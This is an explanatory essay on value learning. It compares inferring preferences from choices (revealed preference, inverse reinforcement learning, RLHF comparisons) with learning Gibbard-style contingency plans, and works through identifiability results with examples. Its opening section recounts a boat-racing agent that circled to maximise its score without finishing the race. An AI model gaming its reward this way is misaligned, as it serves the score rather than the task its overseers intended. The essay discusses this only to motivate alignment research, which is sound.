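# Inferring people's contingency plans versus inferring their preferences from choices

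## How do machines infer values from choices?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people value, instead of having someone write it down. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Writing values down easily goes wrong, even in small cases. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls a boat-racing game in which an agent trained to maximise its score kept going in circles, scoring well but never finishing the race. Most researchers therefore have the machine infer values from people's choices. A less developed alternative, which responds to this method and draws on the philosopher Allan Gibbard, would have the machine learn people's contingency plans, which are what they have decided to do in situations that may never arise.

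### Revealed preference

Economists worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). If a person takes A when B was also available, the observer records that A is at least as good as B for that person. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer attributes to someone based on such records.

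Each choice yields one comparison, but these comparisons form a ranking only if the choices are consistent. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a person who chose A from a menu that also held B never choose B and reject A when both are available. Given the person's choices from every menu of two or three options, this axiom is enough to guarantee a ranking without loops. But nobody observes every menu, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* points out, so economists use a strong axiom that covers chains of choices. Under this axiom, someone who chooses A over B, and elsewhere B over C, must never choose C and reject A.

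With shopping data, an observer can use prices to work out what else the shopper could have afforded. Suppose that apples cost £2 and pears £1, and a shopper buys three apples. The next week the prices swap and the same shopper buys three pears. Each week, the other week's basket cost half as much. If more fruit is always better than less, these choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which no utility function (a number for each basket, higher for better ones) can explain. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases can be explained by a continuous utility function that rises with the quantities bought if and only if they contain no loops like this one. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey this central result in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

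The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because without the requirement that more is better, a constant function, on which the shopper is indifferent between all baskets, can explain any purchases. The observer also has to describe the options correctly. In an example from the Stanford entry, a guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but on the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home. This breaks the weak axiom, but the guest's choice isn't odd, because the guest learned something about the host from the second offer.

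Most economists did not follow Samuelson in removing mental states from the concept of preference. Value learning can hardly remove them either, because a machine that will act on someone's behalf needs more than a summary of that person's past choices.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Shopping baskets are one-off choices, but an action often changes which choices come later. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has terms for describing this. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets them out formally, and an office loan can illustrate them.

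Ana has a colleague who now and then asks to borrow fifty pounds until payday. A *state* is how things stand when Ana has to act: who is asking, what is in her account, whether the last loan came back. Her *actions* are to lend or to decline. The *environment* comprises the states, the available actions and the rule by which actions lead to new states, which may involve chance (most loans come back, some do not). A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each state $s$ and action $a$. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Finally there is the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. The model treats Ana as maximising the expected value of

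$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Suppose going without the money gives Ana a reward of $-1$ now, the colleague's goodwill gives her 2 one step later, and declining gives her 0 throughout. With $\gamma = 0.9$, lending is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, so Ana lends. With the same rewards but $\gamma = 0.4$, lending is worth $-0.2$, so she declines.

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this by taking behaviour in a known environment and looking for the reward function that would make the behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and two years later Ng and Russell presented the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. To keep the search manageable, researchers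 often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, so they only have to find the weights. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which IRL recovered a reward with 24 features from the behaviour of an expert helicopter operator, and a remotely controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres from that reward.

Russell's reason for inferring a reward function, instead of simply copying the policy, was that rewards transfer better to new environments. A slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still specifies the goal. If Ana's employer starts offering advances on salary, her record of lending is a poor guide to what she will do next, but the value she puts on money and on goodwill should still be a good one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect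 this with Robert Lucas's older critique of forecasting models in economics. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a forecast for new circumstances has to rest on whatever produces the rules.

This depends on finding the right reward function, but Ng and Russell already recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that is zero everywhere fits all behaviour, much as the constant utility function fits all purchases. Their heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. The chosen reward function is not necessarily the person's own. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an engineer who only wants to imitate a demonstrator can use a false reward function as long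 as it helps the imitation. A false reward function is not good enough for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about.

### The exponential choice model

People also slip, and a strict optimality assumption would force the learner to find a reward that justifies every slip. So the learner needs an observation model, an assumption about how a person's values produce the evidence it sees. The usual one makes better actions exponentially more likely:

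$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of that action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted later rewards if the person goes on to act well. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions $a'$ and makes the probabilities add to one. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, choice approaches perfect optimisation. For Ana, $Q$ is 0.8 for lending and 0 for declining, so the probability of a loan is 50% at $\beta = 0$, 69% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 5$.

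To infer values, the learner inverts the formula with Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses about Ana, that goodwill is worth 2 to her and that it is worth nothing. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of a loan is 69% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. Observing one loan raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 72%, and observing a second loan in the same circumstances raises it to 87%.

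*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of human behaviour as choices. The designer first specifies which options the person was choosing from, then what robot behaviour each option amounts to. Someone who hits a robot's off switch could have left it alone, so the learner treats the act as a choice of "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do. The paper also derives the exponential form from a weak premise. If a person on average comes within some margin of the best option, the exponential is the most noncommittal distribution over their choices. The first step is the less reliable one, because the options are often implicit and the designer may get them wrong. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the formula, applying it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

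Comparisons matter most in practice, since they are now a standard way to train language models. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. That is a choice from a menu of two, and the formula gives the probability that the rater picks the first answer as

$$\frac{\exp(\beta r_1)}{\exp(\beta r_1) + \exp(\beta r_2)},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to a large number of these judgments and then train the model to produce answers that score well on it. The data look quite unlike a recording of a helicopter pilot, but the inference is the same. Some recent work uses both kinds of data. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from them what several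 distinct values amount to in a given setting and how heavily an agent weighs each, in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network.

### What choice-based inference takes for granted

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) group IRL and learning from feedback under the "preferentist" approach. Its descriptive claims are that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. Its normative claims are that rationality means maximising expected utility, and that an aligned AI system maximises the satisfaction of its user's preferences, or of everyone's preferences in aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this approach. They call it a cluster of views rather than a unified theory, and hold that most approaches to alignment assume at least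 two of its parts. Their account seems a fair description of what the standard methods assume.

The inference itself rests on three assumptions:

- People act nearly optimally, and the learner knows in what way they fall short.
- One stable reward function lies behind all of a person's choices.
- Choices in the situations that occurred are an adequate guide to the rest.

The first is widely known to be false as it stands. The exponential model allows for random slips, but many human errors are systematic. Skalse and Abate point out that most IRL work assumes people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk itself, whereas behavioural research finds that people give extra weight to the present and often care about risk for its own sake. They also report experiments in which a wrong observation model produced large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank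 as the model improved. But improving the model requires deciding which of a person's choices are mistakes, and their choices alone don't provide enough information to do that. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even a learner with a bias towards simple explanations cannot rule out that a person is trying to satisfy their own preferences as little as possible.

Failures of the second assumption are harder to see. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences shift with time, context and company. Some preferences may not even exist until a person has to choose. For example, a person may be unable to rank the death of two acquaintances against the death of a friend, but if events forced them to choose, the learner would still record a ranking.

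Arora and Doshi remark that a complete mapping from states to actions "for all contingencies" usually can't be obtained, whereas recordings of actual behaviour are easy to get. Recordings cover only some of the states, so the learner has to rely on the inferred reward in the others. Comparisons loosen this restriction, since a rater can judge an answer about a situation that nobody has ever been in. But the learner still receives only a choice between two answers, and it interprets that choice with the same formula.

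Gabriel's objection would stand even if all three assumptions held. Revealed preferences are only one thing an AI system might align with, alongside instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values, and these can differ from one another. People can be mistaken in what they do, so even a perfect account of their choices would not settle whether a machine should act on it.

Ana has never managed anyone, but she has decided that if she is ever promoted, she will lend nothing to the people who report to her. She wants to keep to this even if a hard-luck story tempts her on the day. No loan she has made shows this, and she may never be promoted. The rival approach is to learn what a person has decided to do across possible situations, including the rules they endorse and how they want their own later choices to go. The philosophical model comes from Gibbard, who explains judgments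 about what one ought to do as plans of roughly this kind. This approach may not give a machine anything new, since a plan might be a preference under another name, or talk that nobody would act on. Anyone proposing it therefore has to explain what a plan is, what evidence could show that a person has one, and whether a machine that had learned Ana's plans would act differently, in a situation new to both of them, from one that had only watched her lend.

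## What is a contingency plan, and how does it differ from a preference?

Gibbard's account began as an answer to a puzzle about the word "ought". Two people can agree on everything science could establish and still disagree about what someone ought to do, as the philosopher G. E. Moore argued a little over a century ago. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard proposed that they disagree about what to do. On his view, someone who concludes that they ought to lend the money has planned to lend it, not detected a special kind of fact about lending. Philosophers call this kind of view expressivist because it explains a word by the state of mind people express when they use it.

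### Ought judgments as plans

The simplest case is a decision on the spot. In an example from *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Daskal, 2009), a speaker with a dry throat says that he ought to take a drink, and so expresses his decision to take one. If he thinks the same about some other situation, he expresses a plan for that situation. Gibbard extends the idea to beliefs as well as acts. We have good evidence for natural selection, but David Hume, who died long before Darwin, did not. According to *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard, 2009), to judge that belief in the theory is warranted for us but was not for Hume is roughly to plan to believe it given our evidence and not to plan to believe it given Hume's.

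In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, a set of lectures at Berkeley, Gibbard (2006) treats feelings the same way. If you take a piece of cake that I had hoped to have, I may feel a flash of resentment, which may fade when I reflect that you had as much right to the cake as I did. I can't choose what to feel, and Gibbard admits that talk of planning a feeling sounds artificial, but my judgment influences the feeling much as a plan influences an act.

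The formula "to think I ought is to plan to" fails when two options are equally good. A person facing two identical loaves will take one without thinking that they ought to take that one. Gibbard therefore splits planning into two stages. The person first forms preferences, or "valences", for and against the options, and then picks one of any that tie for best. Only the first stage counts as judgment, and Gibbard explains its results with the word "okay". To believe that an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. A person ought to do something when it is okay to do it and not okay not to. Ought judgments therefore consist of preferences and restrictions on preferences, which a person forms on the way to a plan. This refinement complicates the later question of whether a plan is anything more than a preference.

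Gibbard's plans also cover situations that the planner will never face. The lectures discuss "wild" contingencies, such as what to prefer if one is Brutus on the Ides of March, the day he and other conspirators killed Julius Caesar. Gibbard's 2003 book explains such planning as a "rehearsal for life". Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, is sceptical, because people readily judge what the president of Venezuela or a character in a fantasy novel ought to do, and Ayars finds it hard to believe that our ancestors gained anything by rehearsing for situations they would certainly never meet. Ayars doesn't think this refutes the theory, since people may have come to enjoy such planning for its own sake. Whether or not the planning is useful to the person who does it, their verdict on Brutus may be informative about their values.

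### Planning as oneself and planning as someone else

Ana's decision to lend nothing to her staff if she is promoted is a *contingency plan* in the ordinary sense. She imagines herself as a manager and decides what she will do. Her plan for being Brutus is stranger, because it is a plan for being Brutus himself, rather than for finding herself in the Roman senate with her own memories and horror of knives. Daskal follows Gibbard in calling this a *hypothetical plan*.

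Daskal explains why Gibbard needs the stranger kind of contingency plan. Jeremy plans to take a drink if he is in the shoes of the man with the dry throat, and Alice plans not to. They seem to disagree about what the man ought to do. But if each plan were an ordinary contingency plan, about Jeremy or Alice in the man's position, Jeremy could consistently add that *Alice* should not drink in that position (perhaps she is fasting), and Alice could add that Jeremy should. They might agree on every plan for every person, which would leave no dispute. To prevent this, Gibbard makes the man's identity part of the situation, so that being in his shoes means being him, with everything that is true of him. Jeremy and Alice are then planning for the same case, and nobody could carry out both plans.

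Planning for the case of being someone else takes care, because that person may not share the planner's concepts or even language. Gibbard gives the example of Pierre, who speaks only French. An English speaker who thinks that Pierre ought to believe that dogs bark can't be planning for Pierre to accept an English sentence. Gibbard's solution is to imagine being about to turn into Pierre, with all of Pierre's properties. The planner can think in English about what to believe once transformed, and can also plan to accept, as Pierre, the sentence "Les chiens aboient".

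It is doubtful that Gibbard's account explains disagreement as it was meant to. Ayars considers two friends gossiping about whether Mary should leave her marriage. On Gibbard's account, one friend has a plan that requires *her* to leave if she is Mary, and the other has a plan that permits *him* to stay if he is Mary. These plans would clash if one person held both. Ayars argues that when two people hold them, they clash no more than "I'm happy" and "I'm not" do when two people say them about themselves. Any theory on which the content of a judgment depends on who makes it faces a similar difficulty. Dreier points out, though, that two speakers in different spots can still disagree over "It's here" as long as their conversation fixes an area that covers both of them. There seems to be no equivalent of this shared area for being Mary.

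Ayars instead proposes dropping the "if I were Mary" and saying that the friend who thinks Mary should leave has decided, on Mary's behalf, that Mary leave. Similarly, at a restaurant you might ask a friend who knows the menu to choose for you, and the friend's decision ("get the burrito") then replaces your own. But decisions have to be jointly possible. If there is one burrito left, your friend can't decide both that you will have it and that they will. Shea's *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack* shows why this requirement is a problem for the proposal. Bob has promised to visit a lonely great-aunt, who can have only one visitor that weekend. Bob is selfish and has booked a holiday instead, so his sister Ann should go. Yet Bob should still go, because he promised. Both judgments are true, or at least it is coherent to make both, although Ann and Bob can't both visit. Gibbard's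 version can handle this case, since being Ann and being Bob are two different situations and one can plan for each. It has more trouble with judgments about what Ann and Bob should do *together*, because nobody can be two people at once.

Someone who only wants to learn Ana's plans doesn't need to settle much of this dispute, but they must distinguish the two kinds of plan. Suppose Ana says that a colleague who is short of money ought to ask his sister for it. This is a hypothetical plan for the case of being that colleague, who gets on well with his sister and doesn't mind asking. It doesn't show that Ana would ask her own relatives if she were short of money. The two kinds of plan are easy to confuse in ordinary advice because people say "if I were you" for both.

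### Complete plans and commitment

Real plans are partial. Ana has decided what to do about loans to her staff, but has no view about most of the situations she could face. Gibbard works out what a partial plan commits someone to by imagining all its gaps filled in. The result is a *complete plan* (Gibbard's word is "hyperplan"), which covers every possible situation. In the version Ayars sets out, it specifies one or more permitted acts for each person in each possible world. Nobody has such a plan, but Gibbard uses it to say which thoughts are consistent with each other and which follow from others, much as a logician uses a full description of a possible world.

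A small case shows the method. Suppose that Ana considers what to do if she finds a lost wallet, that the wallet might hold £20, £200 or £2,000, and that she can either return it or keep it. A plan that settles on one act for each wallet then has two possibilities for the first, two for the second and two for the third, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete plans. With R for returning and K for keeping, in order of size, they are

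RRR, RRK, RKR, RKK, KRR, KRK, KKR, KKK.

Ana decides to return the £20 wallet, which rules out the four plans that begin with K. She also decides to treat the other two wallets alike, though she hasn't decided how. That rules out RRK and RKR, leaving RRR and RKK. Ana is committed to whatever all the remaining plans share, which here is returning the £20 wallet and treating the other two alike. She is not committed to returning the £2,000 wallet, since she would keep it under RKK.

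A person can be committed to a choice she has never considered. If Ana now decides to return the £2,000 wallet, the only complete plan left is RRR, so she is committed to returning the £200 wallet too, even if she has never thought about that amount. If she instead decides to return the £2,000 wallet but keep the £200 one, no complete plan is left, because she has also decided to treat the two alike. Her plans are then inconsistent, and she has to give up at least one of these decisions.

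Gibbard gives the same account of what is wrong with inconsistent plans for situations that will never arise, which is that no complete plan for living contains them all. Inconsistent plans for ordinary situations have a more obvious fault. If I plan to be in Berkeley today and on top of Mount Kenya today, I will fail to carry out at least one plan. But I will never carry out a plan for being Brutus, consistent or not, so that failure can't be what is wrong with inconsistent plans about Brutus. Strictly, the test also includes beliefs. A set of beliefs, plans and restrictions on plans is inconsistent if no complete plan, together with a full account of how the world might be, fits the whole set.

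Many people fail this test on a problem that Gibbard takes from Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver but will let you pay to have a bullet removed. Most people would pay less to remove one bullet of four than to remove the only bullet. Gibbard argues that they should pay more. Removing one bullet of four raises the chance of surviving from 2 in 6 to 3 in 6. Now imagine a game with two rounds. In the first, the gun holds three bullets and you can't pay to remove any. If you survive, you play a second round with two bullets, and you can pay to remove both. Your chance of surviving both rounds is 1/2 × 4/6, or 2 in 6, if you don't pay, and 1/2, or 3 in 6, if you do. These are the same chances as in the four-bullet game, so you should be willing to pay the same price. But in the second round you are paying to empty a gun with two bullets,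 which is surely worth more than emptying a gun with one.

Decision theorists still argue about such cases, as Gibbard acknowledges, and anyone who rejects his answer has to give up one of the steps. Either way, some strong intuition about a situation that nobody expects to face conflicts with others. This is a worry for anyone who hopes to learn people's plans by asking, because the answers may be inconsistent. If they are, no complete plan fits them all, and the idea of commitment doesn't help. A person is committed to whatever holds in every complete plan that remains, and when none remain, that condition is trivially met by everything.

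### The factual property that a plan picks out

Every complete plan divides possible acts into those that are okay and those that are not. One can describe each okay act in purely factual terms, join the descriptions with "or", and so obtain a factual property that all and only the okay acts have. If Ana settles on RRR, the property is being the return of a lost wallet. If she settles on RKK, it is being either the return of a wallet with £20 in it or the keeping of one with £200 or £2,000. Ana hasn't decided between these plans, but there is such a property on both, so she is committed to there being one. Gibbard argues that the same holds for everybody, whatever their plans. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, describe this argument as an attempt to bridge the gap between expressivism and its traditional opponent, realism, since it concludes that words like "ought" signify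 a natural property.

This is attractive for value learning because a machine could represent the property without adopting the plan. Anyone who says "Ana ought to return the wallet" expresses a plan, but "Returning the wallet is among the acts that Ana's plan permits" is a claim about Ana, and evidence can count for or against it. A machine could therefore accurately model a swindler's plans without being inclined to swindle anyone.

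The property may be of little use to the person, however. Daskal gives the example of a plan to buy low and sell high. It picks out the right trades, but nobody can follow it, because people find out only afterwards whether a price was low. If a learner describes Ana's plan in terms she couldn't apply at the time, its description fits her acts but doesn't capture what guides her. Outside a toy example, the full property is also an endless list of situations and acts. To infer what the plan requires in a new situation, a learner has to guess at a shorter description, and several will fit the acts it has observed.

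In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton objects to inferring what actual people are committed to from what they would accept if their beliefs and plans were complete. Under the principle, a person is committed to a claim if they would accept it in every complete state they could reach without changing their mind, that is, by adding opinions and dropping none. A complete state includes a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. Morton has no idea who the next three prime ministers of Canada will be, and he knows this, so he believes that his beliefs on the subject are incomplete. If he added an opinion about each prime minister and dropped nothing, he would have a full set of opinions about them while still believing that the set was incomplete, and no sane person thinks that way.

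If only states that a real thinker could be in are allowed, the principle commits Morton to something plainly false. A real thinker with complete opinions would notice that they were complete, so every allowed state would include the belief "my opinions are complete", and the principle would commit Morton to that belief now. If states that no real thinker could be in are allowed too, the principle is true, Morton grants, but too weak for Gibbard's purposes. Some of these states settle every act, so that an outsider could see which factual property the okay acts share, yet also contain the belief that no such property covers them all. Since the claim that there is such a property fails in some complete states, nobody is committed to it.

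This problem doesn't affect the wallet example, which concerns only three sums of money, and nothing in Ana's plans refers to how much she has planned. A learner that works with a short list of situations can use the method without running into the problem. It is harder to avoid Morton's more general point that we make many of our plans because we are limited, and would make very different ones if we were not. Ana's rule about lending to her staff looks like a plan she made because of her limits. She can't check every hard-luck story, and she knows that a sad one would sway her. If she could see at once who would repay, and who would feel pressed to borrow from the boss, she might well have no rule and decide case by case. Filling in the gaps in her plans as if she had unlimited time and information may therefore produce plans that she should not follow, given her limits. A learner would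 do better to extend her plans to situations she might really face, with the knowledge she would have there.

### Whether a plan is only a wider preference

An economist could reply that contingency plans are just preferences, which were never limited to options that someone has actually been offered. A person can prefer Lisbon to Vienna without having been near either, and Ana can prefer declining to lend over lending in the event of promotion. The economist could therefore say that Ana has a preference over many imaginary menus, without bringing in Gibbard.

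Formally, the economist is right. If every act that a complete plan permits earns a reward of 1 and every other act earns 0, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of those rewards will do exactly what the plan permits, since there is always some permitted act to take next. A reward function can therefore represent any complete plan's requirements on acts, as long as its states record everything on which the plan depends. Leonard Savage, building on ideas of Frank Ramsey, proved a less trivial result that supports the same conclusion. He showed that if a person's choices under uncertainty meet certain conditions of coherence, the person chooses *as if* they had numerical values for outcomes and maximised their expected value. Gibbard accepts those conditions, or something close to them, as requirements on plans, and his own explanation of "ought" and "okay" starts from preferences. Ayars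 notes that some expressivists use preferences where Gibbard uses plans.

A contingency plan covers more situations than a record of choices does, but no more than a preference over every possible situation. Wider scope therefore doesn't explain how plans differ from preferences.

Someone with no preference between two options may have concluded that either is okay, or may still be undecided. Ayars imagines choosing from a rack of nearly identical black dresses before a party and taking the one directly in front. She doesn't think she should take that one, only that any of them would be okay. A person who is still making up their mind also has no preference for one dress over another, but hasn't finished thinking. We can represent this difference precisely in the wallet example by letting a plan permit both acts. Each wallet then has three possible statuses (return it, keep it, or either),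 which makes 27 complete plans instead of 8. If Ana has decided that the £20 wallet must go back and that the other two have the same status, three plans remain. While she is undecided, all three stay open. If she concludes that either act is okay with the larger sums, only one plan remains, and it permits both acts. Seeing her return one £200 wallet wouldn't tell an observer whether she had reached that conclusion or was still undecided.

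But preference theory can represent indecision too. It allows gaps, where a person has not ranked two options, as well as ties, where the person ranks them equally. Several candidate rankings can represent an undecided person, just as several complete plans can. The distinction between gaps and ties is a problem for any method that infers a single ranking, as most inverse reinforcement learning does when it reports one reward function, but it doesn't show that plans differ from preferences.

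Perhaps plans differ from preferences in being open to reasons. I may like tea better than coffee without being able to say why, but a plan usually rests on reasons. In Gibbard's example, a smoker counts the fact that a store sells cigarettes in favour of going there. The smoker can then ask whether to count that fact in favour, and may cite the enjoyment of smoking, or count the chance of suffering against it. Without the enjoyment, there would be no case for the trip. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) adds that a person who uses a consideration to settle what to do treats it as counting for or against the act, whether or not they believe that it does. A learner that knew these considerations could tell which changes in the world would undo the plan.

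This is useful, but many preferences rest on reasons too. I prefer the train to the coach because it is faster, and would stop if it weren't. Gibbard also concedes that the chain of reasons ends in considerations a person weighs for no further reason, so plans too ultimately rest on something like bare liking or aversion. Philip Pettit has raised a more awkward doubt about whether Gibbard's planners need to reason at all. A creature could have plans that fit together, and adjust them as its circumstances changed, without ever asking itself what to do or what counted in favour of doing it. If that is possible, human beings bring openness to reasons to their planning, but having a plan doesn't require it. We would then need evidence beyond the plan itself to infer that a person has reasons for it.

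Disagreement gives a clearer contrast, at least with preferences in the everyday sense. If you like Lisbon and I like Vienna, neither of us is wrong, but if you think Mary should leave and I think she shouldn't, each of us thinks the other is mistaken. Ayars's objection was that Gibbard's plans don't fully explain this. But her paper also gives a reason not to replace them with preferences. She writes that one can obviously judge that someone should do something without wanting them to do it. In chess, for example, I can see that my opponent should take my queen and still hope that she doesn't. A machine that recorded my judgment as a preference about what happens on the board would infer the opposite of what I want. To represent the judgment correctly, the economist needs a preference *for the case of being my opponent*, which is effectively a hypothetical plan.

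A plan settles something. For Ayars, a decision is the state that closes deliberation and shapes what the person then intends, leaving open only what can be picked arbitrarily. She compares it to a passenger who reads the map and tells the driver where to turn. A preference can feed into deliberation without closing it. Ana might feel strongly inclined to help a tearful junior colleague, know that she feels it, and still have decided against lending. A plan also differs from a forecast. In *Prediction and Decision*, people with the power to steer your behaviour tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but you have not decided to. Plans are not mere dispositions either, and Horowitz (2025) argues that we assess the two differently. On this view, it is good to be disposed to conditionalize, that is, to revise one's beliefs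 by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, but conditionalization is a bad plan by the standards we naturally apply to plans.

A plan settles what to do, so its parts have to be jointly possible, whereas a person can want incompatible things. I can want to spend spring break in Cancun and also want to spend it in Paris, but I can't coherently plan both. Shea's work suggests that people's judgments about what they ought to do are sometimes more like wants. In one of her cases, Claire should drive to the hospital to visit her sick uncle. But whenever she sets out, she gives in to the spa next door and never reaches him, and the same will happen this time. So she should stay home and phone him, which she can't do if she drives. Many philosophers accept both judgments, but Claire can't plan to do both things. Shea suggests that an expressivist could tie each plan to a different set of options, one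 that includes a successful visit and one that doesn't. If so, a learner that asked Claire what she ought to do would also have to find out what her answer assumed about her willpower.

An economist could use "preference" to mean whatever ranking a person reaches after weighing everything. Ana's considered preference would then be to decline, and it would settle the matter as firmly as any plan. I don't think anyone can rule out that use of the word, and not much depends on it. But suppose Ana, now a manager, hears a sad story and lends fifty pounds. If the machine has only a ranking that it revises to fit her choices, it will conclude that she prefers lending after all. If it has recorded that she had settled the question, it can also consider that she changed her mind or broke her own plan. Michael Bratman's work on why intentions resist reconsideration can help it judge which is more likely.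 Even Gibbard and Ayars would interpret the loan differently. Gibbard holds that when people act against their own judgment, part of them doesn't really accept it, so the loan would be some evidence that Ana's plan was never wholehearted. Ayars thinks a person can judge wholeheartedly and still give in, in which case the loan shows less about what Ana had decided than about how hard it is to refuse a colleague in tears.

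## What do observed choices leave open that a plan would settle?

Even if the economist is right that a plan is just a preference covering more situations, knowing what a person would do in those extra situations could still be useful. A person's behaviour in one environment usually fits many reward functions, which can favour quite different acts in another environment. A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out, apart from differences that don't matter. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly when choices make a reward function identifiable, and their theorems also show how much a plan could add.

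### How many rewards fit the same behaviour

Choices reveal very little if a person always takes the best action, because a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else will always fit. Imperfect choices reveal more, because their frequencies show how much better one option is than another. Cao and colleagues use a variant of the exponential choice model in which a person receives the ordinary rewards plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of their choice probabilities. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one is certain, so the bonus favours varied behaviour. It makes the exponential rule the best policy, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$ and later bonuses included in the value of each action. The bonus is a mathematical device, useful even if people don't enjoy variety.

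Suppose an observer knows the environment, $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the exact probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of every action in every state, and none of these probabilities is zero. The observer now picks any number $v(s)$ for each state. According to the paper's first theorem, exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ the best policy and $v(s)$ the value of being in each state:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

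Here $f(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The term $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is zero for an action the person is certain to take and falls as the action becomes rarer, so rarer actions have to be worse. The sum is the average value of the states the action leads to. We subtract it because an action that leads to good states needs less immediate reward to explain why people take it. The last term is the same for every action in a state and brings the state's total value to $v(s)$.

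The formula comes from taking logarithms of the exponential choice rule and solving for the reward. But it takes a proof to show that $v$ can be anything. The rewards from the formula give each state a true value, and the excess is that value minus $v$. Cao and colleagues show that the smallest excess is at least $\gamma$ times an average of the excesses in later states, and so at least $\gamma$ times itself. No negative number satisfies this when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the smallest excess can't be negative. The same argument applied to the largest excess shows that it can't be positive, so the true value equals $v$ in every state.

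Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $nk - n(k-1) = n$ remain free, one for each state. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves 100 of the reward's 400 dimensions open. Longer observation makes estimates of these probabilities more precise but never reduces the number of open dimensions. Economists who study sequences of choices knew of the problem well before computer scientists solved it in this form. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues.

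### The evening course

The freedom to choose $v$ can matter a lot. Tom works on contracts. At the start of each one, he can take or skip an evening course that is useful only to that employer. He then stays trained or untrained until the contract ends and has no further decisions to make. The contract has a 10% chance of ending before each new period, and since Tom gets nothing from it afterwards, this works like a discount factor of 0.9. We set $\lambda = 1$. Over many contracts, Tom takes the course half the time.

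Under Reward A, taking the course doesn't change Tom's reward. He has no reason to prefer either option, so he takes the course with probability 50%. Under Reward B, the course gives him a reward of −9 at once and 1 in every later period while the job lasts. The expected later rewards add up to $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, which cancels the initial loss, so the probability is again 50%.

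The theorem produces both rewards from the same behaviour. Let the untrained state have value 0 and the undecided state value $\log 2$, the bonus for an even choice between two worthless options. If the trained state also has value 0, the formula gives the course a reward of $\log \tfrac12 - 0 + \log 2 = 0$, as in Reward A. If the trained state has value 10, the course gets $\log \tfrac12 - 0.9 \times 10 + \log 2 = -9$, and each period spent trained gets $-0.9 \times 10 + 10 = 1$, as in Reward B. More generally, if the trained state has value $10p$, the course gets $-9p$ and each period spent trained gets $p$, and these rewards fit Tom's record for any $p$. If $p$ is negative, he enjoys the course but is worse off afterwards.

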